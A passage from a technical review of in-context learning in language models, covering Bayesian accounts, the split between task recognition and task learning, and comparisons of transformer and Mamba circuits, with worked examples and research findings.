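A match between a network's outputs and the Bayesian formula is weak evidence of Bayesian inference if a simpler rule matches them just as well. After three draws of "1" from a source of 0s and 1s, a rule that copies observed frequencies gives another 1 a probability of 1, while Bayesian inference with a uniform prior gives it 0.8. After 300 draws, the two rules give nearly the same probabilities, so short prompts are a better test than long ones.

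Stronger evidence would come from finding activations that represent the posterior, or the counts from which it follows, and changing them to see whether the predictions change as Bayes' rule requires. Agarwal and colleagues found something like this representation in a Mamba model that had to track a process with five hidden states. The activations in its last layer formed five clusters, one for each state. The evidence would be stronger still if an intervention acted like a change of prior without altering the weight of each demonstration.

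### Which prior?

The argument from training loss implies that the prior is the distribution of tasks in the training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether trained transformers have this prior. Each regression task was a list of eight weights drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. They trained each network on a fixed set of $M$ tasks and varied $M$ across networks.

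The optimal predictor for the training tasks averages their weight vectors $w^{(i)}$:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. A task that fits the demonstrations badly gets almost no weight. For new tasks from the same Gaussian, the optimal predictor is ridge regression, which can arrive at weights that are in nobody's training set.

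With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks matched the first predictor, doing well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, they moved toward ridge regression. The effect of further training changed at a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). More training on the same tasks made the networks less like ridge regression just below the threshold but more like it above, where they solved new tasks almost optimally. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks.

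Raventós and colleagues called the behavior above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the networks no longer used the training tasks as their prior, even though doing so would have lowered their training loss. The simple argument from training loss is right about which function is best for the training data, but it fails here because the networks did not learn that function, and they generalized better as a result.

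Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that both predictors are Bayesian and differ only in their priors. One prior covers the tasks in the training set, and the other covers the distribution from which those tasks came. Across three kinds of problem, they described transformers as weighted averages of the two predictors, with weights that depend on task diversity and the length of training. With three fitted numbers for each setting, their model explained about 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. (Why training favors one predictor over the other is a separate question.)

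They are right that ridge regression is Bayesian, and they did not choose the priors after seeing the results, since the design of the experiment fixed both priors. But their reply weakens the original account, in which knowing the training data was enough to work out what an ideal in-context learner would predict. Now we also need to know which prior the network has come to use.

### A test that exact Bayesian prediction must pass

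A Bayesian predictor can't, on average, change its predictions by generating a demonstration and conditioning on it before it answers. In the example with two tasks and no demonstrations yet, it would complete "Turkey ->" with "Istanbul" 26% of the time, which would raise the probability of "largest city" from 0.20 to 0.69. It would generate "Ankara" the other 74% of the time, which would lower that probability to 0.027. The average probability is still $0.26 \times 0.69 + 0.74 \times 0.027 = 0.20$.

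Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for this feature, which they call the martingale property. If $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$ are the observed examples, it requires that

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

for every $k$, so the forecast for the next example must equal the average forecast for any later one. They illustrate why this matters with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a model fills in the missing results, its forecast for a patient shouldn't depend on whether that patient comes 51st or 100th.

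Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 random draws and let them generate more. In one test, the models saw 50 draws of 0 or 1. When they generated 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they generated 100, they fell outside that range more often. Every model but GPT-3.5 clearly fell outside the expected range when the draws came from a Gaussian distribution, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so on a task about symptoms and diseases, written in words. A Bayesian predictor's uncertainty should also shrink at a known rate as the prompt gets longer, but in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly. The researchers concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

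They falsified a somewhat narrower claim. The martingale property follows from Bayesian inference if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Bruno de Finetti proved that predictions for an infinite exchangeable sequence always have the form of Bayesian averaging over a hidden parameter. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) accordingly applies this representation only to transformers whose predictions are exchangeable. But order matters in ordinary text, so there is good reason for the predictions of a model trained on it to depend on order. In the hidden Markov models that Xie and colleagues used, neighboring examples depend on each other, so even exact inference can be sensitive to order. Their four-layer transformer's accuracy varied by 10–40% across orderings of the same demonstrations. A failed martingale test therefore doesn't refute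 their version of the account, but it does show that language models don't represent, or don't use, the fact that a series of coin flips has no meaningful order.

Small errors can also accumulate over a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step, the chance of at least one departure in 100 steps is 63%. Falck and colleagues kept their continuations short for this reason.

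Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors and measure their extra loss per prediction relative to a Bayesian reference. After 256 draws of 0 or 1, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the version with 14 billion. To avoid probabilities of zero, they mixed 1% uniform guessing into the models' predictions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, averaging the smaller model's predictions over 16 orderings of the demonstrations changed its accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%.

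They also compared the models with a rule that copies observed frequencies. With one example from a source of four symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model was 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the frequency rule's. With 256 examples, the difference was only 0.001 bits, as expected, since the two rules converge. They then found activations that encode the counts of 0s and 1s and patched them from one prompt into another. This restored about 88% of the difference between the two prompts' predictions, while patching random directions of the same kind restored none. The experiment shows that the network uses the counts, but a non-Bayesian frequency rule would need them too. The evidence for specifically Bayesian prediction therefore comes mainly from the comparison at small sample sizes.

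These results don't fully answer Falck and colleagues, because a small error on the next token can still grow into a large drift when the model keeps conditioning on its own output. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) still uses the martingale property as a standard for a model's successive answers to a question but doesn't assume that the examples are exchangeable.

Chlon and colleagues trace much of the order sensitivity to the way transformers encode position. When they reset the position numbers within each demonstration, the variance across orderings in Qwen2.5 fell by a factor of about 21. They also trained small transformers with no position encoding, and the variance fell to essentially zero. The second result is less informative because these networks averaged over positions before predicting, so they couldn't have been sensitive to order. Still, if position encoding is the main cause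 of order sensitivity, findings about it may not apply to in-context learners with a different design.

### Examples and steering as changes to one posterior

On the Bayesian account, we should be able to change a model's prediction either by giving it more evidence or by changing its prior. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes that demonstrations provide evidence and activation steering changes the prior. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations during a run, much as Todd and colleagues did with function vectors.

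The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. The model received up to 128 examples of yes-or-no questions with the answers that the persona would give, followed by a new question. To build the steering vector, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations on one set of contrasting examples from its average activations on the other. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, $N$ the number of examples and $m$ the strength of steering, the proposed relation is

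$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $b$ represents the prior log-odds, $a$ the effect of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ how quickly evidence accumulates. The equation makes three predictions. The probability $p$ should follow an S-shaped curve as $N^{1-\alpha}$ increases, and another as $m$ increases. The two effects should also add up on the log-odds scale, which fixes the number of examples at which the persona's answers become the more likely ones:

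$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With the made-up values $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the switch would take 36 examples without steering and 16 with steering that adds 2 to the log-odds.

The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas at steering strengths held out from the fitting. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. The pattern also held on a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn that the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences had changed places.

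This goes beyond input-output agreement, because intervening on the activations had the effect that changing the prior should have. Still, the equation is a form of logistic regression and would fit any system in which examples and steering contribute separately to the log-odds, whether or not that system computes a posterior. The exponent also departs from the simplest Bayesian model, in which independent examples of equal strength add evidence in proportion to $N$ and $\alpha$ is zero. The researchers instead fitted $\alpha$ to the data, because real models gain less from each further example. The additive pattern broke down under very strong steering. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. The researchers leave open how the network computes the likelihoods, so several kinds of attention heads could be doing it.

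### What a shared function offers to someone who wants a kind

The Bayesian account offers a reason why different mechanisms might behave alike. If two networks train on the same mixture of tasks with the same loss, the same function is optimal for both, whatever their circuits. Jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, have no such shared explanation for their resemblance. The Bayesian account also makes testable predictions, unlike the redescription of context as a change in weights. Tasks that were rare in training should need more demonstrations than common ones. A demonstration that fits two tasks equally well shouldn't help a model choose between them. The prior should also matter less as informative demonstrations accumulate.

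If in-context learning is Bayesian inference, some generalizations about it depend on the training data rather than the mechanism. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, derive one from the shape of the prior. If the training distribution gives more weight to extreme tasks, the model should be better at identifying an unfamiliar task from its context but generalize worse when training data are scarce. Their theory covers any model that meets certain smoothness conditions, and their experiments on random processes supported it.

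However, two in-context learners share a function only if they have similar priors and both come close to the optimum. Two of Raventós and colleagues' transformers with the same design could make very different predictions on a new task because one had trained on 64 tasks and the other on 32,768. A finding about how the first handles new tasks wouldn't carry over to the second, but it might carry over to a recurrent network trained on the same 64. Departures from the optimum, such as order effects, drift and failed lookups, depend on the mechanism, so the shared Bayesian description is no reason to expect them to be similar across architectures.

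The Bayesian description also obscures the difference between selecting one of 64 stored tasks and fitting a rule that was never in the training data. Both count as posterior averaging, with different priors, but only the second would help users with a task that is new to the model.

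## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

Selecting a task already learned in training is called task recognition, and acquiring an input-output mapping that training did not supply is called task learning. An ordinary few-shot score can't separate them. A model may label movie reviews correctly because it realizes that the prompt is about sentiment, which it knows from training, or because it works out the rule from the labels. Changing the labels helps to tell these apart:

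| Review | Correct labels | Random labels | Arbitrary symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | positive | negative | # |
| I left after an hour | negative | negative | @ |
| Dull from start to finish | negative | positive | @ |
| The best cast of the year | ? | ? | ? |

The right answer to the last line is "positive" in the first two versions and "#" in the version with symbols. A model that could only recognize tasks would do as well with random labels as with correct ones, because the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" still show what the task is, but it would have to guess with symbols. A model that could only learn from the pairs would succeed with symbols and fail with random labels, because random labels follow no rule.

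Pure recognition has a simple formal definition. For demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x$,

$$p\left(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\right) = p\left(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\right).$$

On the right, the inputs and labels are two separate collections, so it makes no difference which label goes with which input.

### What random labels showed

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, demonstrations with random labels. They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, but tested the largest models on only six of them. With 16 demonstrations, replacing correct labels with random ones usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

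Other changes often lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3–16 points in most comparisons. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5–16 points when the models predicted the label from the input in the usual way. The demonstrations therefore seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs and labels look like and how the prompt is laid out.

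Random labels are a fairly weak test, since with two options about half of them are still right. Min and colleagues also tested demonstrations in which every label was wrong. A model that follows these should get nearly every answer wrong, but in three of the four cases they report, the models kept 92–100% of the benefit of having demonstrations. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, performance fell by nearly 10 points. They also found a gap of nearly 14 points between correct and random labels on one dataset of financial phrases. They cite later work by Junyeob Kim and colleagues in which reversed labels hurt classification substantially. The labels mattered, though much less than in ordinary training.

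They concluded that if learning means picking up the input-label rule from the demonstrations, these models did not learn new tasks from their prompts. They also suggested that in-context learning may not work on a task whose rule the model hasn't already learned. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2022, but experiments with random labels can't test it, because they measure how well a model does without a usable rule in the prompt, not whether it could use one.

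### Separating the two abilities

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, added the version with arbitrary symbols. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets. For the symbol version, they removed all instructions and used numbers, letters or punctuation marks as labels. Training can still lead models to associate these symbols with certain classes, such as "0" with "negative", so the researchers randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt.

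Accuracy with random labels stayed largely flat as models grew and as prompts got longer. With eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above chance, and the smallest OPT model about 5. With symbols as labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct labels. The largest LLaMA model showed the same upward trend but didn't reach its accuracy with correct labels.

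This is good evidence that the two scores measure different abilities. It also explains why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from the labels, since most of their experiments used 16 demonstrations and models with 13 billion weights or fewer. Anyone making a general claim about in-context learners, such as "more demonstrations help", has to specify which ability they mean.

But the scores are imperfect measures. Random labels give a learner misleading evidence, so a large model's score with them reflects recognition minus whatever harm the false pairs do. The symbol version is also less novel than it seems. The model can already tell a good review from a bad one, so with two classes it only has to learn which symbol stands for which, a single bit of information. Pan and colleagues accept that a model might map the pattern in such a prompt back to concepts from training, and that one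 could call this an advanced form of task recognition. In their results, accuracy with symbols rose more slowly for the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another than for sentiment, as one would expect if learning the symbols depends on a distinction the model can already make.

### How the abilities combine

A model can rely on both of these abilities at once. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, describe prompts by two independent properties: whether the model recognizes the task, and whether any demonstration resembles the new input. To test for recognition, they decoded the model's activations at a label into words and looked for the name of the task. In a prompt that paired France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, "capital" became the top-ranked word at layer 17. When they replaced the cities with "bar" and "foo", "capital" never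 ranked near the top.

If the model recognized the task and no demonstration resembled the query, a single demonstration gave most of the benefit. If it did not recognize the task but had a similar example, it copied that example's label, right or wrong. If it did not recognize the task and had no similar example, it tended to repeat the label of the first demonstration. When models recognized the task but the similar example had the wrong label, smaller ones tended to copy that label, and larger ones more often relied on what they had learned in training. Copying from a similar example is a third strategy. It depends on the labels but does not extract a general rule from them, so sensitivity to labels is not enough to establish task learning.

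Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, argue that recognition and learning compete while a model trains. They measured accuracy with random labels and with symbols at 17 checkpoints in the training of each of several language models. They counted competition whenever one score rose and the other fell between neighboring checkpoints, each by more than one percentage point. They defined its intensity as the size of the fall divided by the size of the rise, so a 4-point rise with symbols and a 2-point fall with random labels would give an intensity of 0.5.

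Every model showed some competition, and in several models it occurred more than half the time. Models with more intense competition on average tended to end up worse at ordinary few-shot tasks, with a correlation of −0.591. Within the Pythia family, competition was generally less intense and began earlier in larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger network can give each ability more units of its own.

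The evidence for competition is weaker than it may sound. Two scores that fluctuated independently would move in opposite directions about half the time, so frequent opposite movements don't show that one ability grows at the other's expense. The correlation comes from a small number of models that also differ in their data and training. In two models that the researchers examined closely, few-shot accuracy tended to rise during the training intervals with competition. Scores alone can't establish whether the abilities share parts of the network, so answering that question requires a setting in which researchers can identify the mechanisms.

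### Four ways to continue a sequence

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, built one using Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state, so a table of transition probabilities describes it completely. They drew $K$ such tables at random, each with ten states, and trained small transformers to predict the next state in sequences from these $K$ chains. Then they tested the networks on sequences from new chains. The network has to work out a whole table of probabilities for each new chain, unlike in the sentiment task with new symbols.

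A network can do this by memorizing the $K$ tables in its weights and using the sequence to work out which one produced it. It can also generalize, estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself. Either approach can use single-state statistics (how often each state occurs) or pair statistics (how often one state follows another), which makes four strategies.

A smaller example shows how they differ. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and training used two chains. In the first, A changes to B with probability 0.9 and B changes to A with probability 0.9. In the other, A changes to B with probability 0.3 and B to A with probability 0.5. The network reads

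```
A B A B A B A A B A
```

and has to predict the next state. B makes up 4 of the 10 states, but it follows A in 4 of 5 cases.

| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalize from single states | B is 4 of 10 states | 0.40 |
| Generalize from pairs | B follows A in 4 of 5 cases | 0.80 |
| Memorize, identify from single states | 45% first chain, 55% other chain | 0.57 |
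| Memorize, identify from pairs | 99% first chain, 1% other chain | 0.89 |

The table leaves out a small constant that the study's two generalizing predictors also add to each count. Both memorizing strategies are Bayesian averages over the training chains. If the sequence comes from one of those chains, identifying the chain from pairs is the best strategy, and it needs less text than estimating the probabilities afresh. A memorizing network still predicts as if the sequence came from the training chains even when it comes from a new one.

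The transformers had two layers, each with an attention head followed by a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. Early in training, they all predicted from single-state frequencies. With few training chains, they then moved to memorizing, at first from single states and gradually from pairs. With many, they switched abruptly to generalizing from pairs. At intermediate values of $K$, they generalized for a while and then began memorizing, which made them better on the training chains and worse on new ones.

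### Two circuits

To find the mechanism behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed.

Networks that generalized from pairs used a *statistical induction head*. This is the two-layer circuit researchers had found in language models, except that it averages over all matches. In the example, the current state is A, so the circuit finds the five earlier A's, collects the states that followed them (B, B, B, A, B) and estimates a probability of 0.8 that B comes next.

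Networks that memorized from pairs also attended to the previous state in the first layer, but then did something different. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a *task recognition head*, although it takes up both layers:

1. **Encode.** At each position, the first layer turns the current state and the one before it into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
2. **Pool.** The second attention head spreads its attention broadly over the sequence and averages these vectors. The average is the task vector:

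$$\varphi_n = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \cdots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}.$$

3. **Decode.** The last feedforward block combines the task vector with the current state $s_n$ to predict the next one: $\hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$.

The encoding step has to be nonlinear. If the vector for a pair were just the sum of one vector for its earlier state and another for its later state, the average over pairs would depend only on how often each state occurred. Long repetitions of "A A B B" and "A B A B" would then have nearly the same task vector, although B follows A half the time in the first and every time in the second. The first feedforward block supplies the nonlinearity, so the mechanism needs that block as well as attention.

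The patching test provides the most direct evidence. The researchers ran a network trained on 128 chains on a sequence from one chain, saved the output of the second attention head, and inserted that output into a run on a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted using the first chain's transition probabilities, applied to the current state of the second sequence. Patching in the other direction worked too. In the smaller example, a network given a sequence from the chain in which A usually stays A would start predicting B after A, because the patched vector identified the alternating chain.

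In further tests, simple decoders could recover the chain's identity from the task vector particularly well when $K$ was small enough for the network's size. They never recovered the pair statistics as well as one would expect if the vector's role were to encode them. The vector in these networks therefore seems to represent which stored chain is likely, much as the Bayesian account would suggest.

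These results favor treating recognition and learning as two kinds, because they differ in mechanism and that difference explains how their behavior differs. The statistical induction head works on new chains because it estimates the probabilities from the sequence, whereas the memorizing circuit can retrieve only what is stored in the weights and so fails on new chains.

### Which circuit forms

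The number of training chains determines which circuit a network ends up with, through two thresholds that have different causes.

Near $K = 94$, the outcome depends on which circuit forms first. The statistical induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorizing takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on receives more of the training signal, which slows the other. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks at $K = 94$ with different random seeds. Some formed the induction head early, while others still had not formed it after 50,000 training steps.

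Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the growth of attention to the previous state, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain had produced each sequence made memorizing easier and raised the threshold about tenfold. In both cases the network could memorize more before it learned to generalize, so it took more chains for the network to generalize instead of memorize.

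The seed experiment shows that an in-context learner's behavior can't always be predicted from its architecture and training data. Near this threshold, networks with the same design and the same distribution of chains can develop different circuits and respond differently to new tasks. Farther from it, the number of chains reliably predicts how a network will behave.

The threshold $K_2^*$, near $K = 7000$, seems to come from limited capacity. Below it, a network that has learned to generalize will eventually memorize. The time this takes grows roughly as $(K_2^* - K)^{-2}$, so halving the distance to the threshold makes it about four times as long. A network above the threshold should go on generalizing indefinitely, though this is an extrapolation from finite training runs. A separate estimate of the threshold, based on the shrinking share of chains that networks memorize, is about 5,000.

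In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one decoder layer lowered the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten, while adding an encoder layer hardly changed it. Apparently the network can identify a chain easily but runs out of capacity to store and retrieve thousands of transition tables. The values 94 and 7,000 are specific to these small networks and ten-state chains, and should not be expected in a language model. Raventós and colleagues found a different threshold for regression.

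### Where behavior and circuit come apart

The task recognition head can also generalize to new tasks, which weakens the case for two kinds of in-context learning. Gibson and colleagues trained a simplified model of this circuit, which could not form an induction head, on increasing numbers of chains. With enough chains and a large enough task vector, it matched the best generalizing strategy on chains outside its training set. The vector needed roughly $10 \times 10 = 100$ dimensions, enough to hold a full table of transition probabilities. The decoder could then read the probabilities from the vector instead of retrieving a stored table.

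Size alone was not enough, because with few training chains the model memorized even when its task vector was large enough to hold the whole table. The researchers found the same dependence in the full transformer when they forced the second attention head to attend equally to every position, which rules out the induction circuit. All four strategies appeared once the network was wide enough.

| Circuit | Few training chains | Many training chains |
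|---|---|---|
| Encode, pool and decode | Memorizes | Can generalize, if the task vector is large enough |
| Statistical induction head | Usually does not form | Generalizes |

So we can't use the presence of the encode-pool-decode circuit to predict whether a network will handle a new task, and a network that succeeds on new tasks may not have an induction head.

A defender of the two-kinds view could fairly reply that this description of the circuit is too coarse. The task vector identifies a stored chain in the memorizing networks, whereas in a generalizing version it has to carry the transition statistics. If we count these as different mechanisms, each mechanism again has one behavior. Bechtel and Mundale raised this problem of grain about brains. But the finer description doesn't restore a one-to-one match, because generalization still has two mechanisms, matching earlier states and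 pooling statistics into a vector. This kind of network can generalize by pooling, but the unmodified transformers used the induction head, and the researchers had to block the induction circuit to make a full transformer pool instead.

Whether the two generalizing circuits are better treated as one kind or two depends on the finding. Both approximate the same predictor, so findings about how accuracy on a new chain improves with sequence length should carry over from one to the other, but findings about which attention pattern to disable should not.

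Recognition and learning can also coexist in one trained network. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of die rolls, on regression problems and on Markov chains. For sequences from known tasks, they could describe the activations $h_t$ in a middle layer approximately as

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \nu_{s_t} + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k,$$

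where $\mu_t$ is an average, $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token, and $\theta_k$ is the task vector for training task $k$. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to 1 and approximate the posterior probabilities of the tasks.

A network can't handle every new task by mixing the ones it has stored. Suppose it has stored two tasks, a die that favors 1 and a die that favors 2. No mixture of them favors 6. Yan and colleagues prove a more general result. If new tasks can vary in many more directions than the task vectors span, and a network's predictions change smoothly with its activations, then it can predict those tasks accurately only by representing them partly outside that span. In their trained networks, the information about new tasks lay in directions nearly at right angles to the task vectors. These directions appeared only when training included enough different tasks. So if recognition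 and learning are two kinds of thing, they are kinds of process, and one network can carry out both.

### The same split in language models

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads for recognition and learning in Llama, Qwen and Yi models with between 3 and 34 billion weights. They scored a head as a recognition head if its output pointed toward the set of possible labels, and as a learning head if it favored the correct label over the others. They then tested the models on seven classification datasets with the top 3% of each kind of head disabled.

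In Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, disabling recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling learning heads reduced that share by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30% because the model, which still usually answered "positive" or "negative", chose between them less well. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, leaving no rule to learn, disabling the learning heads had little effect. These results are decent causal evidence for a division of labor between the two kinds of heads in models trained on ordinary text.

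However, this division differs somewhat from the one Gibson and colleagues found. In these language models, the induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads, whereas in the Markov-chain networks the induction head was the mechanism for learning. The results differ partly because the two groups use "recognition" differently. Yang and colleagues use it to mean identifying which labels are possible, while Gibson and colleagues use it to mean identifying a stored task, including its whole input-output rule.

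The structure of the prompts probably explains the rest. A review prompt often ends with a token like the colon after "Sentiment". An induction head finds the earlier colons and retrieves the labels that followed them, whatever each review said. This helps the network recognise the task by showing which labels are in use, but it doesn't show how to choose between them. In a Markov chain, the network needs to learn what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, so the same matching operation carries out the learning.

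## Whether transformers and state-space models use the same circuit

Almost every circuit described so far belongs to a transformer and depends on attention heads. Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't contain an induction head or a function-vector head, but it could carry out the same steps with other parts.

### Inside a Mamba layer

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, treat sequence modeling as a compression problem, where the difficulty is choosing what to keep in a fixed-size state. Mamba's update to that state depends on the token, whereas earlier state-space models applied the same update to every token. Those models could reproduce items that appeared at regular intervals but had trouble when the items were scattered irregularly among filler, because they couldn't treat important tokens differently from unimportant ones.

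At each position $t$, a Mamba layer does three things:

1. **Convolution.** The layer replaces its input at position $t$ with a weighted mix of the inputs at $t$ and the few positions before it, normally four positions in all. The weights of this mix are the same everywhere in the text. Call one number (one "channel") of the result $c_t$.
2. **Update.** From the mixed input, the layer computes a step size $\Delta_t$, a vector $B_t$ that determines where in the state to write, and a vector $C_t$ that determines what to read. It then updates the state for that channel:

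$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\,c_t.$$

3. **Readout.** The layer reads $y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$ from the state, scales it by a gate that also depends on the input, and adds the result to the token's running representation.

The entries of $A$ are negative, so a larger $\Delta_t$ makes the state forget more of its old value and take in more of the new token. If $A$ is −1 and $\Delta_t$ is 0.1, the state keeps 90% of its old value and takes in little of the new token. If $\Delta_t$ is 2, it keeps only 14% and the new token dominates.

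A Mamba layer can therefore combine tokens in two ways. The state carries information over long distances, and the convolution provides what *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes as a local memory of the last few tokens. Mamba's version of induction depends heavily on the convolution.

### How different are the architectures?

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, showed that some state-space models and some forms of attention are the same computation written in two ways. Their result applies to a simplified update in which the whole state decays by a single factor $a_t$ between 0 and 1. Substituting each state into the next one gives

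$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (a_t a_{t-1} \cdots a_{s+1})\,(C_t \cdot B_s)\,x_s.$$

On the right, $C_t$ acts as the query, $B_s$ as the key and $x_s$ as the value. The layer compares the current token with every earlier one and adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query and discounted by age. If every $a_t$ is 1, there is no discount and the formula is linear attention, which is attention without softmax and can carry out a step of gradient descent.

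For example, let the state be a single number with a decay factor of 0.5. Suppose three tokens have $B$ values of 1, 2 and 1 and $x$ values of 4, 3 and 2, and the last token has $C = 2$. The state goes from 4 to $2 + 6 = 8$ to $4 + 2 = 6$, so the output is $2 \times 6 = 12$. In the attention form, the three tokens contribute $0.25 \times 2 \times 4 = 2$, $0.5 \times 4 \times 3 = 6$ and $2 \times 2 = 4$, which also add up to 12. The recurrent form needs only the latest state, while the attention form uses all three tokens.

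Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu built on this result, uses the simplified update, whereas the original Mamba allows different parts of its state to decay at different rates. Ordinary transformers fall outside the equivalence because they use softmax, and Dao and Gu note in a footnote that, despite their title, the connection covers only certain kinds of attention. Still, the boundary between the two families isn't sharp. Removing softmax from a transformer, adding a decay factor and putting a short convolution in front produces something close to Mamba.

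The equivalence shows only what a layer can compute, and networks with the same kind of layer can learn to use it differently. Pythia and Qwen3 models are all transformers, but some copied the nearest example while others applied the definitions in the prompt. Researchers therefore have to look inside trained networks to find out whether Mamba and transformers learn the same circuit.

### Do they represent the same things?

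Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers. The models suit the comparison because they are similar in size, learned from the same collection of text and split it into the same tokens. Individual units in the two networks hardly matched, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Many of these features respond to one recognizable thing, such as a punctuation mark or a topic. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder, with 24,576 features, for each layer of each model.

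They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it. These correlations averaged 0.74. To judge whether this was high, they repeated the matching with a second Pythia model, trained from a different random starting point, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

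| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of a second Pythia model | 0.76 |
| A second set of features from the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the random seed did. Matching features also tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 5 of Pythia usually had its counterpart around layer 10 of Mamba. The researchers repeated the comparison with RWKV, another recurrent language model, and reached the same conclusion.

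The comparison may slightly overstate Mamba's similarity to Pythia, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match as it did in the second Pythia model. Wang, Ge and colleagues also ran the search in the other direction, which reverses this advantage, and say that their conclusion held. A bigger limitation is that the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, such as a suffix or a digit. These matches are the least surprising, since any model of English needs to detect suffixes. Complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

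Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, where only 5% of features are transferable between Mamba and a transformer. The number appears in one paragraph of an appendix, with an activation similarity of 0.78, an "architectural equivalence" of 0.57 and a functional similarity of 0.23. They don't explain there what makes a feature transferable, and they don't say what percentage would be transferable between two transformers, so it is hard to know whether 5% is low.

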